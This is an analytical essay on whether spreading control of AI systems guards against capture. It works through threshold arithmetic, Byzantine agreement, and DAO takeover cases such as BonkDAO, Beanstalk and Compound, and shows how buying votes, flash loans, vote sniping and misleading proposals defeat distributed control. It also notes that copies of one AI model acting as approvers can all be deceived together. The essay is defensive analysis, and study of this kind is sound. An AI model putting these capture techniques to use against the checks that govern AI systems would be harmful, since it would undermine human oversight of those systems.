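# Does distributing control of an AI system protect it from capture?

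## The claim, and what "distributed" can mean

Control of an AI system is distributed when several holders share the power to change or use the system. A holder can be a person, a company or a machine, and its share can be a vote, a cryptographic key, the right to publish new versions, or a complete copy of the trained model. For most leading AI systems, one company trains the model, keeps its weights (the numbers that training produces) on servers it controls, and decides who may use it. Many people regard that concentration as a danger in its own right, and argue that an AI system would be harder to steal, corrupt or misuse if nobody controlled it alone. This idea has had few tests in AI so far, but many more in digital treasuries, open-source software, elections and company boards, where people have divided control for years while others tried to take it from them.

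### The claim and its advocates

The strongest version of the claim is that distributing control removes a single point of failure. An attacker who robs, buys, deceives or threatens a sole controller gets the whole system. When many holders share control, the attacker has to do this to many of them, and those who stay honest can notice the attempt and undo it.

The broadest recent endorsement is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories defend open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. They argue that closed models can suffer breaches and misuse that outsiders never detect, and that relying on a few of them leaves "a small number of single points of failure". Some signatories have money at stake. Shepard (2026)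 pointed out in Fortune that wider use of open models could raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. That financial interest doesn't make the security argument wrong, but the letter supports the argument with an analogy to open-source software and offers no measurements.

Open-science researchers make a more political case. In the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski grants that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the instinct to centralize access is reasonable. But Konwinski objects that a handful of companies then decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". Konwinski argues that safety comes from error correction, as in medicine and aviation, where many people could challenge an assumption and find the mistake. Konwinski wants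 a well-funded research commons, but explicitly does not call for openness at all costs.

A third group wants to build the division of control into the technology. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) proposes governing AI projects through decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. A DAO's rules and treasury run on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in agreement), and its members change them by voting. To show what goes wrong without a DAO, the paper cites Google in 2018, where some 4,000 employees petitioned against military use of the company's technology and persuaded management to give up a contract. The employees had no vote, so management could still reverse its decision. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab imagine hospitals, laboratories and individuals pooling data and computing power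 with no central overseer. They argue that spreading control reduces the risk of catastrophic failure from "a single compromised component".

For *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center drew on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found working alternatives to concentrated AI almost everywhere, with two large exceptions, chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) gives the reason to expect these exceptions to last: more intelligence has so far required more computing power, data and electricity, so AI systems grow larger and sit in ever larger data centers, and concentration of power could be the "default path".

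Some of the people who run concentrated systems share the worry, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whose most powerful models remain closed. He fears that a few companies or people will end up controlling AI, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. Altman added that fear of AI escaping human control could itself bring this about, by persuading people to trade away liberty for safety.

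### The doubters

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the open letter three days later in a post on the company's website. He agreed with much of it and opposed a ban on open-weight models. The disagreement concerns what happens after release, when nobody can easily monitor how people use an open model or keep guardrails on it, and nobody can withdraw it. Amodei also thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. In biology, for instance, a capable model might let someone weaponize a virus quickly, while the defense would take years. He wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so this side also has a commercial interest.

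Both sides agree that the original developer can't control released weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The Microsoft letter concedes both points. Releasing the weights removes the single controller whom an attacker might capture, who is also the only party who could have stopped misuse.

Other doubters criticize shared government rather than open release. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticizes proposals to give authority over AI to the communities it affects, which the essay associates with groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. According to the essay, it is often unclear which community is meant, the people who attend participatory sessions tend to be activists, academics and professionals, and the proposals contain no mechanism to stop an organized minority from taking over. The institute instead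 wants power to answer to several authorities at once. For example, a medical licensing body, a malpractice insurer and a procurement officer can each refuse an AI tool on their own grounds. The institute admits that such checks affect the use of AI but do not reduce the concentration of frontier development. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that distributed systems cope badly with shocks that hit everything at once, and so recommends some central functions, including oversight bodies with subpoena power.

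Some of the best objections come from the advocates themselves. Clifton and colleagues warn that a coordinated group could take over a DAO and its treasury by buying enough governance tokens (tradable assets that carry votes), and that one person can hide behind many wallets. They also warn that every voter who must see a dangerous discovery could leak it, and that an AI system running on a blockchain would be difficult to shut down. Singh and colleagues accept that malicious participants are harder to handle without a central authority. They propose a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" to enforce the rules, but this brings back a small group worth capturing. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026), which favors decentralized AI, also concedes that using a blockchain guarantees nothing and that the result depends on design and governance.

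*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that neither concentrating control of AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability, whether anyone can contest a decision, and where authority lies in practice. That is probably right, but it is too general to help anyone choose an arrangement. To get further, we need to know exactly what an attacker is trying to do and what obstacles they face.

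### Capture, accident and regulation

Capture means that one party gains effective control of a system that should answer to others, by theft, purchase, deception or pressure. The party can do this without holding a formal position or breaking a rule. For example, someone who buys a majority of votes on an open market may follow every written procedure and still take control from the other voters.

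An accident differs from capture because nobody gains control. In his essay *The meaning of decentralization* (2017), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, gave three separate reasons to decentralize a system. Fault tolerance protects against components that break by chance. Attack resistance makes the system expensive to destroy or manipulate, since it has no central point that is cheap to attack. Collusion resistance makes it hard for some participants to work together against the rest. A design can serve one of these purposes and harm another. For example, spare copies of a secret key protect against a broken hard disk but give a thief more places to look.

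Regulation also limits what holders can do, but a regulator acts under legal powers that courts and legislatures can review, and usually leaves the holders in charge within the rules. The mandatory safety tests that Amodei supports would be regulation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes a June 2026 US order on two Anthropic models that was also, on its face, regulation. If a government used such powers to run a system for its own private ends, that would be capture, though I don't expect the line between regulation and capture to be sharp in practice.

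Rahman (2025), in *Is Another AI Possible*, uses "capture" more broadly, to mean large technology firms using their scale and lobbying to shape AI research, markets and policy to their advantage. This is capture of a field and its regulators, and a particular AI system can be free of it and still be stolen.

### Four arrangements

Buterin distinguished three senses in which a system can be distributed. The architectural sense is about how many physical computers make up the system, and the political sense is about how many people or organizations control those computers. The logical sense is about whether the system behaves as one object or as a swarm, and Buterin's rough test is to cut it in half and see whether both halves still work. A model that runs on thousands of machines in several data centers is architecturally distributed, even if one company controls all of it. *The Four Horsemen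 of Centralization*, from the venture capital firm a16z, uses only the political sense and requires a large, representative base of independent people. The political sense is the one that matters for capture, but counting the people is not enough, because their shares of control can combine in at least four ways.

Distributing control can mean requiring several holders to agree, either all of them or most. In a threshold scheme, any k of n holders must approve an action. One example is a multisig, a digital wallet that acts only after a set number of separate keys have signed. An attacker needs k holders to get an action approved, but n − k + 1 holders who refuse or lose their keys can block everything.

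Control can also rest with a majority of votes, as in a DAO or a shareholders' meeting. This resembles a threshold scheme with a very large n, except that voters often hold unequal numbers of votes and can sell them. Low turnout also reduces the share of all votes needed to win. If holders cast only a tenth of all votes, and that meets the quorum (the minimum for a valid decision), then slightly more than a twentieth of all votes is enough.

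In many systems, any one holder of control can act alone. An open-source project may let every maintainer publish a new version, and a shared training run may accept updates from every participant. Each additional holder then gives an attacker another target, so spreading control makes capture more likely.

Finally, everyone may have a separate copy, as with open weights. This offers real protection, because an attacker who takes over one copy gains no control over the others. But each copy has a single holder with complete power over it, and any flaw in the original release is in every downloaded copy.

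Advocates do not always distinguish these. The Microsoft letter concerns separate copies, while Clifton and colleagues discuss votes, so evidence for one proposal may have little bearing on the other. A single AI company can also contain several arrangements. Suppose a board must vote on a release, three engineers must approve any change to the training code, and any of fifty employees could copy the weights. Only the last of these matters for protecting the weights from theft.

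### Five holders, worked through

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the arrangement. Take five holders, and suppose that over some period an attacker compromises each one with probability 5%, independently of the others. If control requires k of them, the probability of capture is the sum, for every j from k to 5, of

C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5−j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of five. The attacker gets nobody 77.4% of the time, exactly one holder 20.4% of the time, and exactly two 2.1% of the time. The remaining 0.12% covers three or more.

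| Holders needed to act | Capture, holders independent | Capture, with a shared component that fails 2% of the time | Lockout, each key lost with probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single holder | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 24.2% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

Capture is more than four times as likely with five holders as with one if compromising any one of the five is enough, but about forty times less likely if it takes three of the same five. This assumes that each of the five is as hard to compromise as the single holder, which can easily be false, for instance if the five are volunteers and the single holder is a company with a security department. Even if they are equally hard to compromise, a scheme in which capture takes two of the five is safer than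 a single holder only if each holder's risk of being compromised is below about 13%.

The last column gives the risk of the opposite problem, lockout, in which too many keys are lost for anyone to control the system. If all five keys are required and each holder has a 5% chance of losing theirs, the risk of lockout is 22.6%, the same as the risk of capture when any one key is enough. A 3-of-5 scheme keeps both risks at 0.12%, which is much of why intermediate thresholds are appealing.

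If all five holders also rely on one component that has a 2% chance of failing, and its failure compromises all five, the probability of capture under 3-of-5 becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00116, or about 2.1%. That is eighteen times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared component. Requiring a fourth or fifth signature barely helps, because no threshold can reduce the risk below 2%. The component might be the software that shows holders what they are signing, as it was at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

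This is correlated failure, in which several holders fail together because they share software, staff, information or incentives. Buterin called it common mode failure and gave the example of a jet whose four engines all came from one factory, where a rogue employee introduced the same fault into each. In a blockchain, all the computers may run the same buggy program, one company may have built most of the mining hardware, or 70% of the miners may work in a country whose government decides to seize their machines. Buterin also doubted that miners decide independently, because people controlling 90% of Bitcoin's mining power had appeared at the same conference.

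AI adds a source of correlated failure that human holders lack. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by a group at Google DeepMind, proposes four layers of defense for large networks of AI agents, and makes their combined strength conditional on failures being "largely uncorrelated". The group also observes that agents may be copies of one base model, and counts this as an advantage because copies coordinate easily. But it is a drawback for preventing capture. If five copies of a model must approve an action, control is nominally split among five holders, but an input that deceives one copy may well deceive the rest.

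Independence also makes useful coordination harder. Buterin noted that Ethereum's community won praise for agreeing on a fix to an attack and activating it within six days. Holders who never talk to one another are hard to corrupt together, but they would have struggled to coordinate that fix so quickly.

### Holders who lie to each other

When holders must reach agreement by exchanging messages, a compromised holder can do more than misuse its key. It can also tell different lies to different holders. Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, after a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described generals around a besieged city who must agree on a plan. Under the classical bound for unsigned messages, n participants can agree despite f Byzantine ones among them only if n is at least 3f + 1.

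An example with three participants shows why. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants. The first receives "attack" from the commander, then hears from the second that the commander ordered a retreat. The commander may have sent two different orders, or the second lieutenant may be lying. The first lieutenant cannot tell which, because the messages are the same in both cases. With a fourth participant, there are enough honest reports to outvote one liar. Tolerating two liars takes seven participants, so a group of five can tolerate only one.

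Signatures make agreement easier because a lieutenant can no longer invent an order from the commander. If messages also arrive within a known time, honest participants can agree however many traitors there are. But if messages can arrive arbitrarily late, the limit of one third applies again, even with signatures. According to *Decentralisation in the blockchain space*, distributed designs in practice typically tolerate the failure of 30% to 50% of their nodes, though naive decentralization can multiply the points of attack.

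All of this assumes that no more than f participants are Byzantine, and the theorem doesn't establish that this is true. A network of 100 participants can tolerate 33 Byzantine ones, but if all 100 run the same faulty program, one attacker may control them all. An attacker who can freely open new accounts may also exceed the limit without corrupting anybody, by posing as many people under Sybil identities.

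### Questions to put to any case

The arithmetic and the bound together suggest five things to find out about any system whose control is supposedly distributed.

1. How many holders must fall? The count should be of separate parties, whatever the number of accounts or keys, and where votes decide it should start from the votes that people usually cast.
2. Do the holders fail independently? Shared software, a common employer, one country's laws or one underlying AI model can turn five holders into something close to one.
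3. Can they see what they approve? A holder who signs a harmful action by mistake has given the attacker exactly what a stolen key would have given.
4. Is there time to react? Honest holders can do nothing about an action that is over before they hear of it. Some systems therefore impose a timelock, a compulsory delay between approving an action and carrying it out.
5. Who can stop the action? A person or small group with veto authority can cancel it during the delay, and so becomes a target too. With separate copies of a model, there may be nobody to ask.

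## BonkDAO: a treasury taken by buying votes

On July 6, 2026, one buyer took about $20 million from BonkDAO, a DAO whose members voted on how to spend its treasury. The buyer bought enough votes to pass a proposal that sent nearly the whole treasury to an account the buyer controlled, without stealing keys or exploiting a software bug. Control was formally spread very widely, but some 18,000 members did not vote, according to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, an anonymous account of the case.

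### From proposal to execution

Anyone can open as many blockchain accounts as they like without giving a name, so a DAO with one vote per account would hand power to whoever opened the most. DAOs therefore usually give one vote per governance token instead, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024). This removes the advantage of opening extra accounts, known as Sybil identities, because someone who splits 1,000 tokens among fifty accounts still has 1,000 votes. A new DAO typically gives tokens to early users, developers and investors, and the tokens then trade on an open market.

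Anyone who holds enough tokens can submit a proposal. The proposal contains a description for people to read and instructions for the blockchain to carry out, and nothing guarantees that the two match. Members may discuss it on a forum first, but the rules often don't require this. In many DAOs, the software then takes a snapshot of every account's tokens, which fixes how many votes each account has on that proposal. Voting usually lasts several days. If most votes are in favor and the count reaches the quorum, the proposal passes. Some DAOs leave execution to a trusted party and others impose a delay called a timelock, but in some the software carries out the instructions immediately.

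Governance tokens resemble company shares, with some important differences. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the two in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), a study of 48 large DAOs. Shares that a company holds in itself carry no votes, and neither do shares that employees have yet to earn. Governance tokens are interchangeable, so a DAO needs an extra mechanism to exclude tokens that it holds itself or that recipients have yet to earn. In a few of the 48 DAOs, such tokens could be used to vote. Most holders also don't vote. In 32 of the 36 DAOs that require registration, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues found that, on average, only 5% of all tokens were used in votes across 26 DAOs.

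### Six days of voting

BONK is a dog-themed cryptocurrency on the Solana blockchain, with a total market value of about $400 million at the time. BonkDAO voted through Realms, a governance platform that more than 800 DAOs use, according to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026). To pass, a proposal needed yes votes equal to 1% of the supply, or 879.95 billion BONK. Anyone with 100 million BONK, worth roughly $450, could submit one. Once passed, a proposal could be executed with no delay, and no committee or second group of signers had to approve a payment.

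An anonymous account submitted proposal 76, "Sowellian BonkDAO", on June 30. Le (2026) reported in *BonkDAO Treasury Drained in Governance Attack* that the description promised a new council and said yes voters would be eligible to receive BONK. The proposal's instructions would add some metadata and send 4.43 trillion BONK to an account the proposer controlled. Halborn, a blockchain security firm, calls the transfer a hidden clause, but QuillAudits points out that it was visible from the first day, so only people who read just the description would have missed it.

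On July 4 and 5, a second account acquired about 882 billion BONK, barely more than it needed, partly by borrowing. Halborn and QuillAudits put the cost at about $4.4 million. According to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO*, the analytics firm Chainalysis put the purchases alone at $8 million, with the rest borrowed. That figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the vote, because 882 billion BONK was worth only about $4 million at the price that values the treasury at $20 million.

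When voting closed on July 6, only six wallets outside the attacker's control had voted, and the attacker held 99.878% of the votes, by Halborn's count. The tally was 882.4 billion BONK in favor and 0.7 billion against. Those six wallets together had cast about a thousandth of the votes a proposal needed to pass. The treasury transfer went through in the same transaction that closed the vote.

Within about an hour, the voting account began selling its BONK. Later that day the attacker moved most of the treasury into "BONK 2.0", a multisig with three accounts as signers. BonkDAO had not used a multisig to protect that money.

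More than eight hours after the vote, BonkDAO said it was "the target of a malicious governance proposal" and estimated the loss at $20 million, as quoted in The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). It said it had identified the exchange wallets used to buy the votes and had notified law enforcement. It disclosed no technical details, according to Jaupi's *BonkDAO Says $20mn of BONK Drained in Governance Attack* (2026), and did not say how much the attackers had spent, according to Warminsky's *Attackers vote themselves $20 million in BONK cryptocurrency*. Most of the detail therefore comes from firms that sell protection against such attacks. Their commercial interest matters little for the tally and the transfers, because anyone can check these on a public blockchain. The cost of the votes is less certain because the buyer got many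 of them through exchanges.

### What a majority cost

The buyer spent about $4.4 million on votes that unlocked about $20 million, or roughly $4.50 for every dollar spent. If each further 1% of the supply had also cost $4.4 million, the votes needed to meet a quorum of about 4.5% (20 ÷ 4.4) would have cost as much as the treasury was worth.

Token counts alone give nearly the same answer. The attacker took 4.43 trillion BONK, which is 5.0% of the total supply of about 88 trillion. If S is the supply, q the quorum as a fraction of it, and T the number of tokens in the treasury, the votes cost less than the treasury whenever q × S is smaller than T. The token's price cancels out because it applies equally to the votes and the treasury. So as long as BonkDAO kept 5% of all BONK in its treasury, any quorum below 5% was too low, whatever BONK was worth. The first estimate is slightly lower because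 the buyer seems to have paid a little more per token than the price used to value the treasury.

Even a 5% quorum would only have made the attack break even, and it probably would not have been safe, because a buyer still owns the tokens after voting and can sell them. The Defiant reports that the voting account started selling $5.3 million of BONK after the transfer. If a buyer recovers 90% of the purchase price, the votes cost a tenth of what they appear to, and the break-even quorum rises from 4.5% to 45%.

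Two other effects help the defenders. Buying a lot of tokens drives up their price, and news of a theft lowers the value of the stolen tokens. Because of the second effect, Feichtinger and colleagues expected DAOs that keep nearly all their treasury in their own token to be less at risk. The treasury stolen from BonkDAO was in its own token, BONK, and the price fell by at most about 11% that day. That is weak protection, but the attacker had sent only $188,000 worth of the stolen BONK to an exchange in the first days, and selling the rest might have pushed the price much lower.

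A higher quorum also makes it harder for honest members to pass proposals. If about 5% of tokens usually vote, a DAO with a 5% quorum will often be unable to decide anything. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) describes a DAO that passed a proposal to wind itself down only on the second attempt, after cutting its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. If the token price stays the same, a cut like that also reduces the cost of buying a quorum by 90%.

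Feichtinger and colleagues suggest that a DAO instead cap the share of the treasury that one proposal can spend. With a cap of one tenth, the $4.4 million of votes would have released at most $2 million at a time, and members would have had another voting period to respond. QuillAudits recommends a timelock of 24 to 72 hours and a second approval for large payments.

### Borrowed votes, and cheaper ones

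In the best-known earlier case, the attacker used a loan instead of buying votes. The target was Beanstalk, which ran a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady value of about one dollar. On April 17, 2022, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan requires no collateral and is borrowed and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. Feichtinger and colleagues explain that the loan briefly gave the attacker a two-thirds majority, which was enough to execute a proposal immediately through an emergency function. The proposal's description mentioned donating money to Ukraine.

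The attacker emptied the account in 13 seconds, according to *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022). The $182 million is an estimate of the total damage, and the attacker kept less than half of it. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft of users' other assets at about $77 million. The stablecoin fell to about 6.5 cents. The developers offered to let the attacker keep 10% as a reward for returning the rest.

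A snapshot of token holdings taken before voting starts prevents anyone from voting with tokens borrowed for a single transaction. At BonkDAO, it would also have excluded the tokens acquired on July 4 and 5, which counted in a vote that had been open since June 30. Someone could still buy votes before the snapshot, but they would have to commit money earlier and risk a fall in the token's price for longer.

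BonkDAO accounted for most of the losses in a run of similar cases. The security firm Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven between June 9 and August 6, 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. One was Token of Power, whose total supply of 16,384 tokens was so small that a majority was cheap to buy. An attacker bought just over half, passed a proposal to create 10 billion more, and sold the new tokens for about $1.59 million. A higher quorum would not have helped, because the attacker held a true majority of the supply.

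At BarnBridge, a lending project, a stake worth about $600 was enough to pass what looked like a routine software upgrade on July 15. The upgrade gave the attacker control of a contract that users had authorized years earlier to move their money. The users had never withdrawn that permission, so the attacker could use it without them signing anything new. About 50 wallets lost some $777,000 in total.

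The cheapest takeover, relative to the loss, was at Term Finance in August. An attacker paid about $951 for nearly 90% of the votes staked in one pool, according to Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface*, and used them to authorize withdrawals of about $8.5 million. Unlike BonkDAO, Term had a seven-day delay during which the people who had supplied money could veto an approved action. Reports differ on why this safeguard failed. Some describe custom rules that bypassed it, while others say that the full delay passed in public and nobody used the veto. Term's developers had kept an override, which they then used to revoke the DAO's powers over the affected vaults.

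| Case | Votes the attacker used | Cost of the votes | Loss | Loss per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | Two thirds, borrowed for one transaction | About $1 billion, repaid at once | About $182 million in damage | — |
| Token of Power, June 2026 | Just over half of all tokens | — | $1.59 million | — |
| BonkDAO, July 2026 | About 1% of all tokens | $4.4 million | About $20 million | $4.50 |
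| BarnBridge, July 2026 | About 32,000 tokens | $600 | $777,000 | $1,300 |
| Term Finance, August 2026 | Nearly 90% of the votes in one pool | $951 | $8.5 million | $8,900 |

At BarnBridge and Term, much of what the attackers took belonged to users and depositors, who may not have had any votes. Setting a quorum high enough to protect a DAO's own treasury would not have accounted for that money.

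The attacks continued in the autumn. In September, someone spent $20,200 on votes that gave control over $9.5 million in applications on the Neutron blockchain, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The attacker took $1.8 million before operators halted Neutron and then the larger network connected to it. In October, an attacker won control of Hifi Finance with a last-minute vote, and about $1 million in collateral moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). Sentora, which manages investments in such systems, expects more takeovers, partly because prices of small governance tokens have fallen faster than the value of what they control. It also thinks general-purpose AI models make poorly protected DAOs cheaper to find.

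### Theft, or a purchase on the open market?

If the attacker followed all of BonkDAO's written rules, it is not clear that they stole anything. Le quotes Ogle, a pseudonymous cryptocurrency adviser, who asked, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?" *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?* (Castro, 2026) collects several versions of this view. Phil Fogel, co-founder of the risk infrastructure firm Cork Protocol, called the event a hostile takeover of an entity "trading below its liquidation value". The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro found the buyer's position more defensible than much of the voting power in cryptocurrency, because the buyer had paid the market price for it, while many others are allocated theirs.

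The takeover comparison is weaker than it sounds because BONK as a whole was not trading below the value of the treasury. All BONK together was worth about $400 million and the treasury about $20 million, so buying every token to get the treasury would have cost far more than it returned. The purchase was profitable only because 1% of the tokens was enough to control the whole treasury, a flaw that Fogel also criticized.

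Token holders can also break up a DAO lawfully. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how the holders of DigixDAO voted to dissolve it and return the treasury to all token holders in proportion to their holdings. They do not count this as an attack. A similar division of BonkDAO's treasury would have given the buyer about $200,000 and the other $19.8 million to holders who had not sold the buyer any tokens.

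Company law has long dealt with this problem. Patrick Quinn, a lawyer Castro interviewed, said courts would almost certainly invalidate a vote in which a controlling shareholder transferred a company's money to himself. Quinn thought BonkDAO's token holders could try claims of fraud, theft or unjust enrichment. But a claim modeled on shareholder law would require them to show that the buyer owed the DAO a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in its interest, and that may be difficult if the DAO never adopted a corporate structure. Quinn said holders might also sue any developers who had knowingly built the system without safeguards.

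Yes voters were promised rewards that never arrived, which makes the purchase look less innocent. The promise probably did not decide the vote, since the buyer's own tokens were enough to pass the proposal. The episode was a case of capture regardless of what a court decides about ownership.

### A similar proposal that failed

Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) describes a nearly identical attempt earlier in 2026 on hyUSD, a dormant token in the Reserve network. Hypernative sells the monitoring service that detected the attempt. The attacker's proposal would have replaced two of hyUSD's core contracts with unverified code, exposing about $80,000 and the governance tokens that holders had staked. ABC Labs, Reserve's main developer, received an automatic alert as soon as the proposal appeared. It investigated the proposer and the new code, then warned holders on Telegram.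 The holders staked enough tokens against the proposal to outweigh the attacker, who gave up within 24 hours.

BonkDAO's members had six days, far longer than hyUSD's holders needed, but nobody raised the alarm. The timing of the attack may have contributed, because anyone who checked only the vote count would have seen almost no support for the proposal until the buyer voted near the end. A timelock would have given members time to react after the result.

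Warning token holders doesn't always save a DAO, however. In November 2023 an attacker bought tokens in Indexed Finance, a largely inactive project, and proposed to take over its assets. One of the founders urged holders to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly won. Six days later, as Feichtinger and colleagues recount, another attacker came back with more tokens, and the holders didn't have enough votes to win again. Their remaining defense was a proposal they had made earlier, which would have made the assets permanently inaccessible to everybody. The two sides negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. Vetoes have a better record. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that five of ten attacks that relied on acquiring tokens failed, and that in all five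 a trusted party could veto or refuse to certify the proposal.

### When the votes control an AI model

The lesson applies wherever people can buy votes over an AI model, including in the DAO-run AI projects that Clifton and colleagues proposed. Botto, an AI artist that a DAO manages, is a small example (Weiss 2026, *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*). It was among the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, and its holders had registered about 34% of its tokens to vote, a higher share than in most of the others. The same arithmetic does not apply directly to a board whose members cannot sell their seats, or to engineers who must approve a change to a model.

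Setting a safe quorum would be harder for an AI model than it was for BonkDAO. BonkDAO's treasury had a market price, so its members could have calculated how much a majority ought to cost. Control of a model has no such price, and it may be worth far more to one buyer than to everyone else. A government might want to change what the model tells its users, or a competitor might want its weights, and neither would have to resell anything to make the purchase worthwhile.

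Users who had allowed the model to read their email or make payments would be exposed, like BarnBridge's users, to a vote in which they might have no say. The damage could also be harder to undo. Neutron's operators limited the loss by halting a network, but that would not help if someone had bought enough votes to publish the model's weights.

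## Compound: what stopped takeovers and what did not

In July 2024, a group of buyers won a vote at Compound, a DAO that governs a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, by holding back most of their votes until the last 34 minutes. Unlike at BonkDAO, where hardly anyone had voted, Compound's members knew about the buyers and had already defeated two of their proposals, but they lost the third by fewer than 50,000 votes. The members appointed a veto authority afterwards.

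### The last 34 minutes

The buyers spent four months collecting COMP, Compound's governance token, in 29 accounts, according to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. They bought about 564,000 tokens through four exchanges and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound's own lending service. This gave them more than 680,000 of the 10 million tokens in existence. Members discussing the threat on Compound's forum had estimated the total at about 325,000.

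The third proposal would have placed 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, in a vault run by the buyers' group. It received 682,191 votes in favor, 563,591 of them in the last 34 minutes. Until then it had only 118,600, so it probably looked headed for another defeat. The two batches almost exactly match the numbers of tokens the buyers had bought and borrowed, which suggests hardly anyone else supported the proposal.

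This tactic is called vote sniping. It works because most DAOs publish a running count, and people who think their side is winning often don't vote, especially if voting costs a transaction fee. At Compound, members had cast fewer votes against each successive proposal.

Low turnout explains only part of the result. Feichtinger and colleagues found that about 5.1% of all COMP, or 512,000 tokens, took part in an average Compound vote in early 2024. Opponents of the third proposal cast more than 632,000 votes, which exceeded that average total, but they had underestimated how many they needed.

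By the usual measures, Compound was also better protected than most DAOs. In March 2024, at least 12 delegates (people or organizations that vote with tokens assigned to them by others) were needed to form a majority of the delegated votes. New proposals had to wait nearly two days before voting began, and approved ones spent two more days in a timelock before taking effect. But nobody had the authority to cancel an approved proposal. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that a timelock alone only delays a harmful action. At Compound, the delay gave users time to withdraw their money and members time to bargain. The buyers dropped the proposal within days, in return for a plan to pay holders who locked up their tokens.

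A few DAOs have rules against vote sniping. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Either rule would probably have defeated Compound's buyers. The other 44 DAOs in the survey had neither, though one of them, Illuvium, encrypts votes until voting closes so that its members can't be misled by an early lead.

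### Ten attempts to buy control

Compound's vote happened too late to be included in the collection of 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues published in 2024. *On Exercising Governance Power* classed 16 of the same 28 as governance attacks, meaning that a different governance rule would have prevented them. Six of the 16 exploited software bugs, and the other ten relied on acquiring tokens. Bribery was among the cases left out, because according to the paper no governance rule could eliminate it.

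In all five failed token acquisitions, a trusted party could have blocked the proposal. The study also mentions one successful attack, on Yuan Finance, in which a veto authority existed but did nothing. If that was the only successful attack where one existed, the ten cases divide as follows.

| | Attack failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted party could block the proposal | 5 | 1 |
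| Nobody could block it | 0 | 4 |

If trusted parties made no difference, all five failures would fall in the top row by chance once in 42 times. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small sample, but it depends heavily on how the researchers classified each case. Moving one failed attack to the bottom row raises the figure to about one in ten. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because Feichtinger and colleagues found their incidents through news reports, papers, social media and conversations with experts. They probably missed attempts that were blocked or voted down without publicity.

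In September 2021, an attacker bought 4% of Yuan's tokens and passed a proposal that gave them control of its governance. They used it to create new tokens and drain about $280,000 from exchange pools. Feichtinger and colleagues report that further attempts to take the treasury failed because the original developers could veto any proposal. The developers already had this power during the first attack, so the most likely explanation for that loss is that nobody was watching.

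In July 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to Yam Finance with a misleading description that hid a takeover of its $3.1 million treasury. The team received a warning about suspicious activity and canceled the proposal.

### The disagreement over Indexed Finance

Indexed Finance, the inactive project whose members fought off two takeovers in November 2023, is hard to place in that table. In Feichtinger and colleagues' account, no trusted party blocked either attempt. The first attacker bought tokens over ten hours, voted, and sold them before voting closed. Because the attacker then held too few tokens to sustain the proposal, anyone could have canceled it, but nobody did. It failed only because other holders outvoted the attacker.

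The second attacker had enough tokens to win, but settled because members had proposed locking the assets away permanently, and their proposal would have taken effect first. The attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on it. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the DAO's escape to luck and an unorthodox proposal. The DAO then gave control to a multisig run by former contributors.

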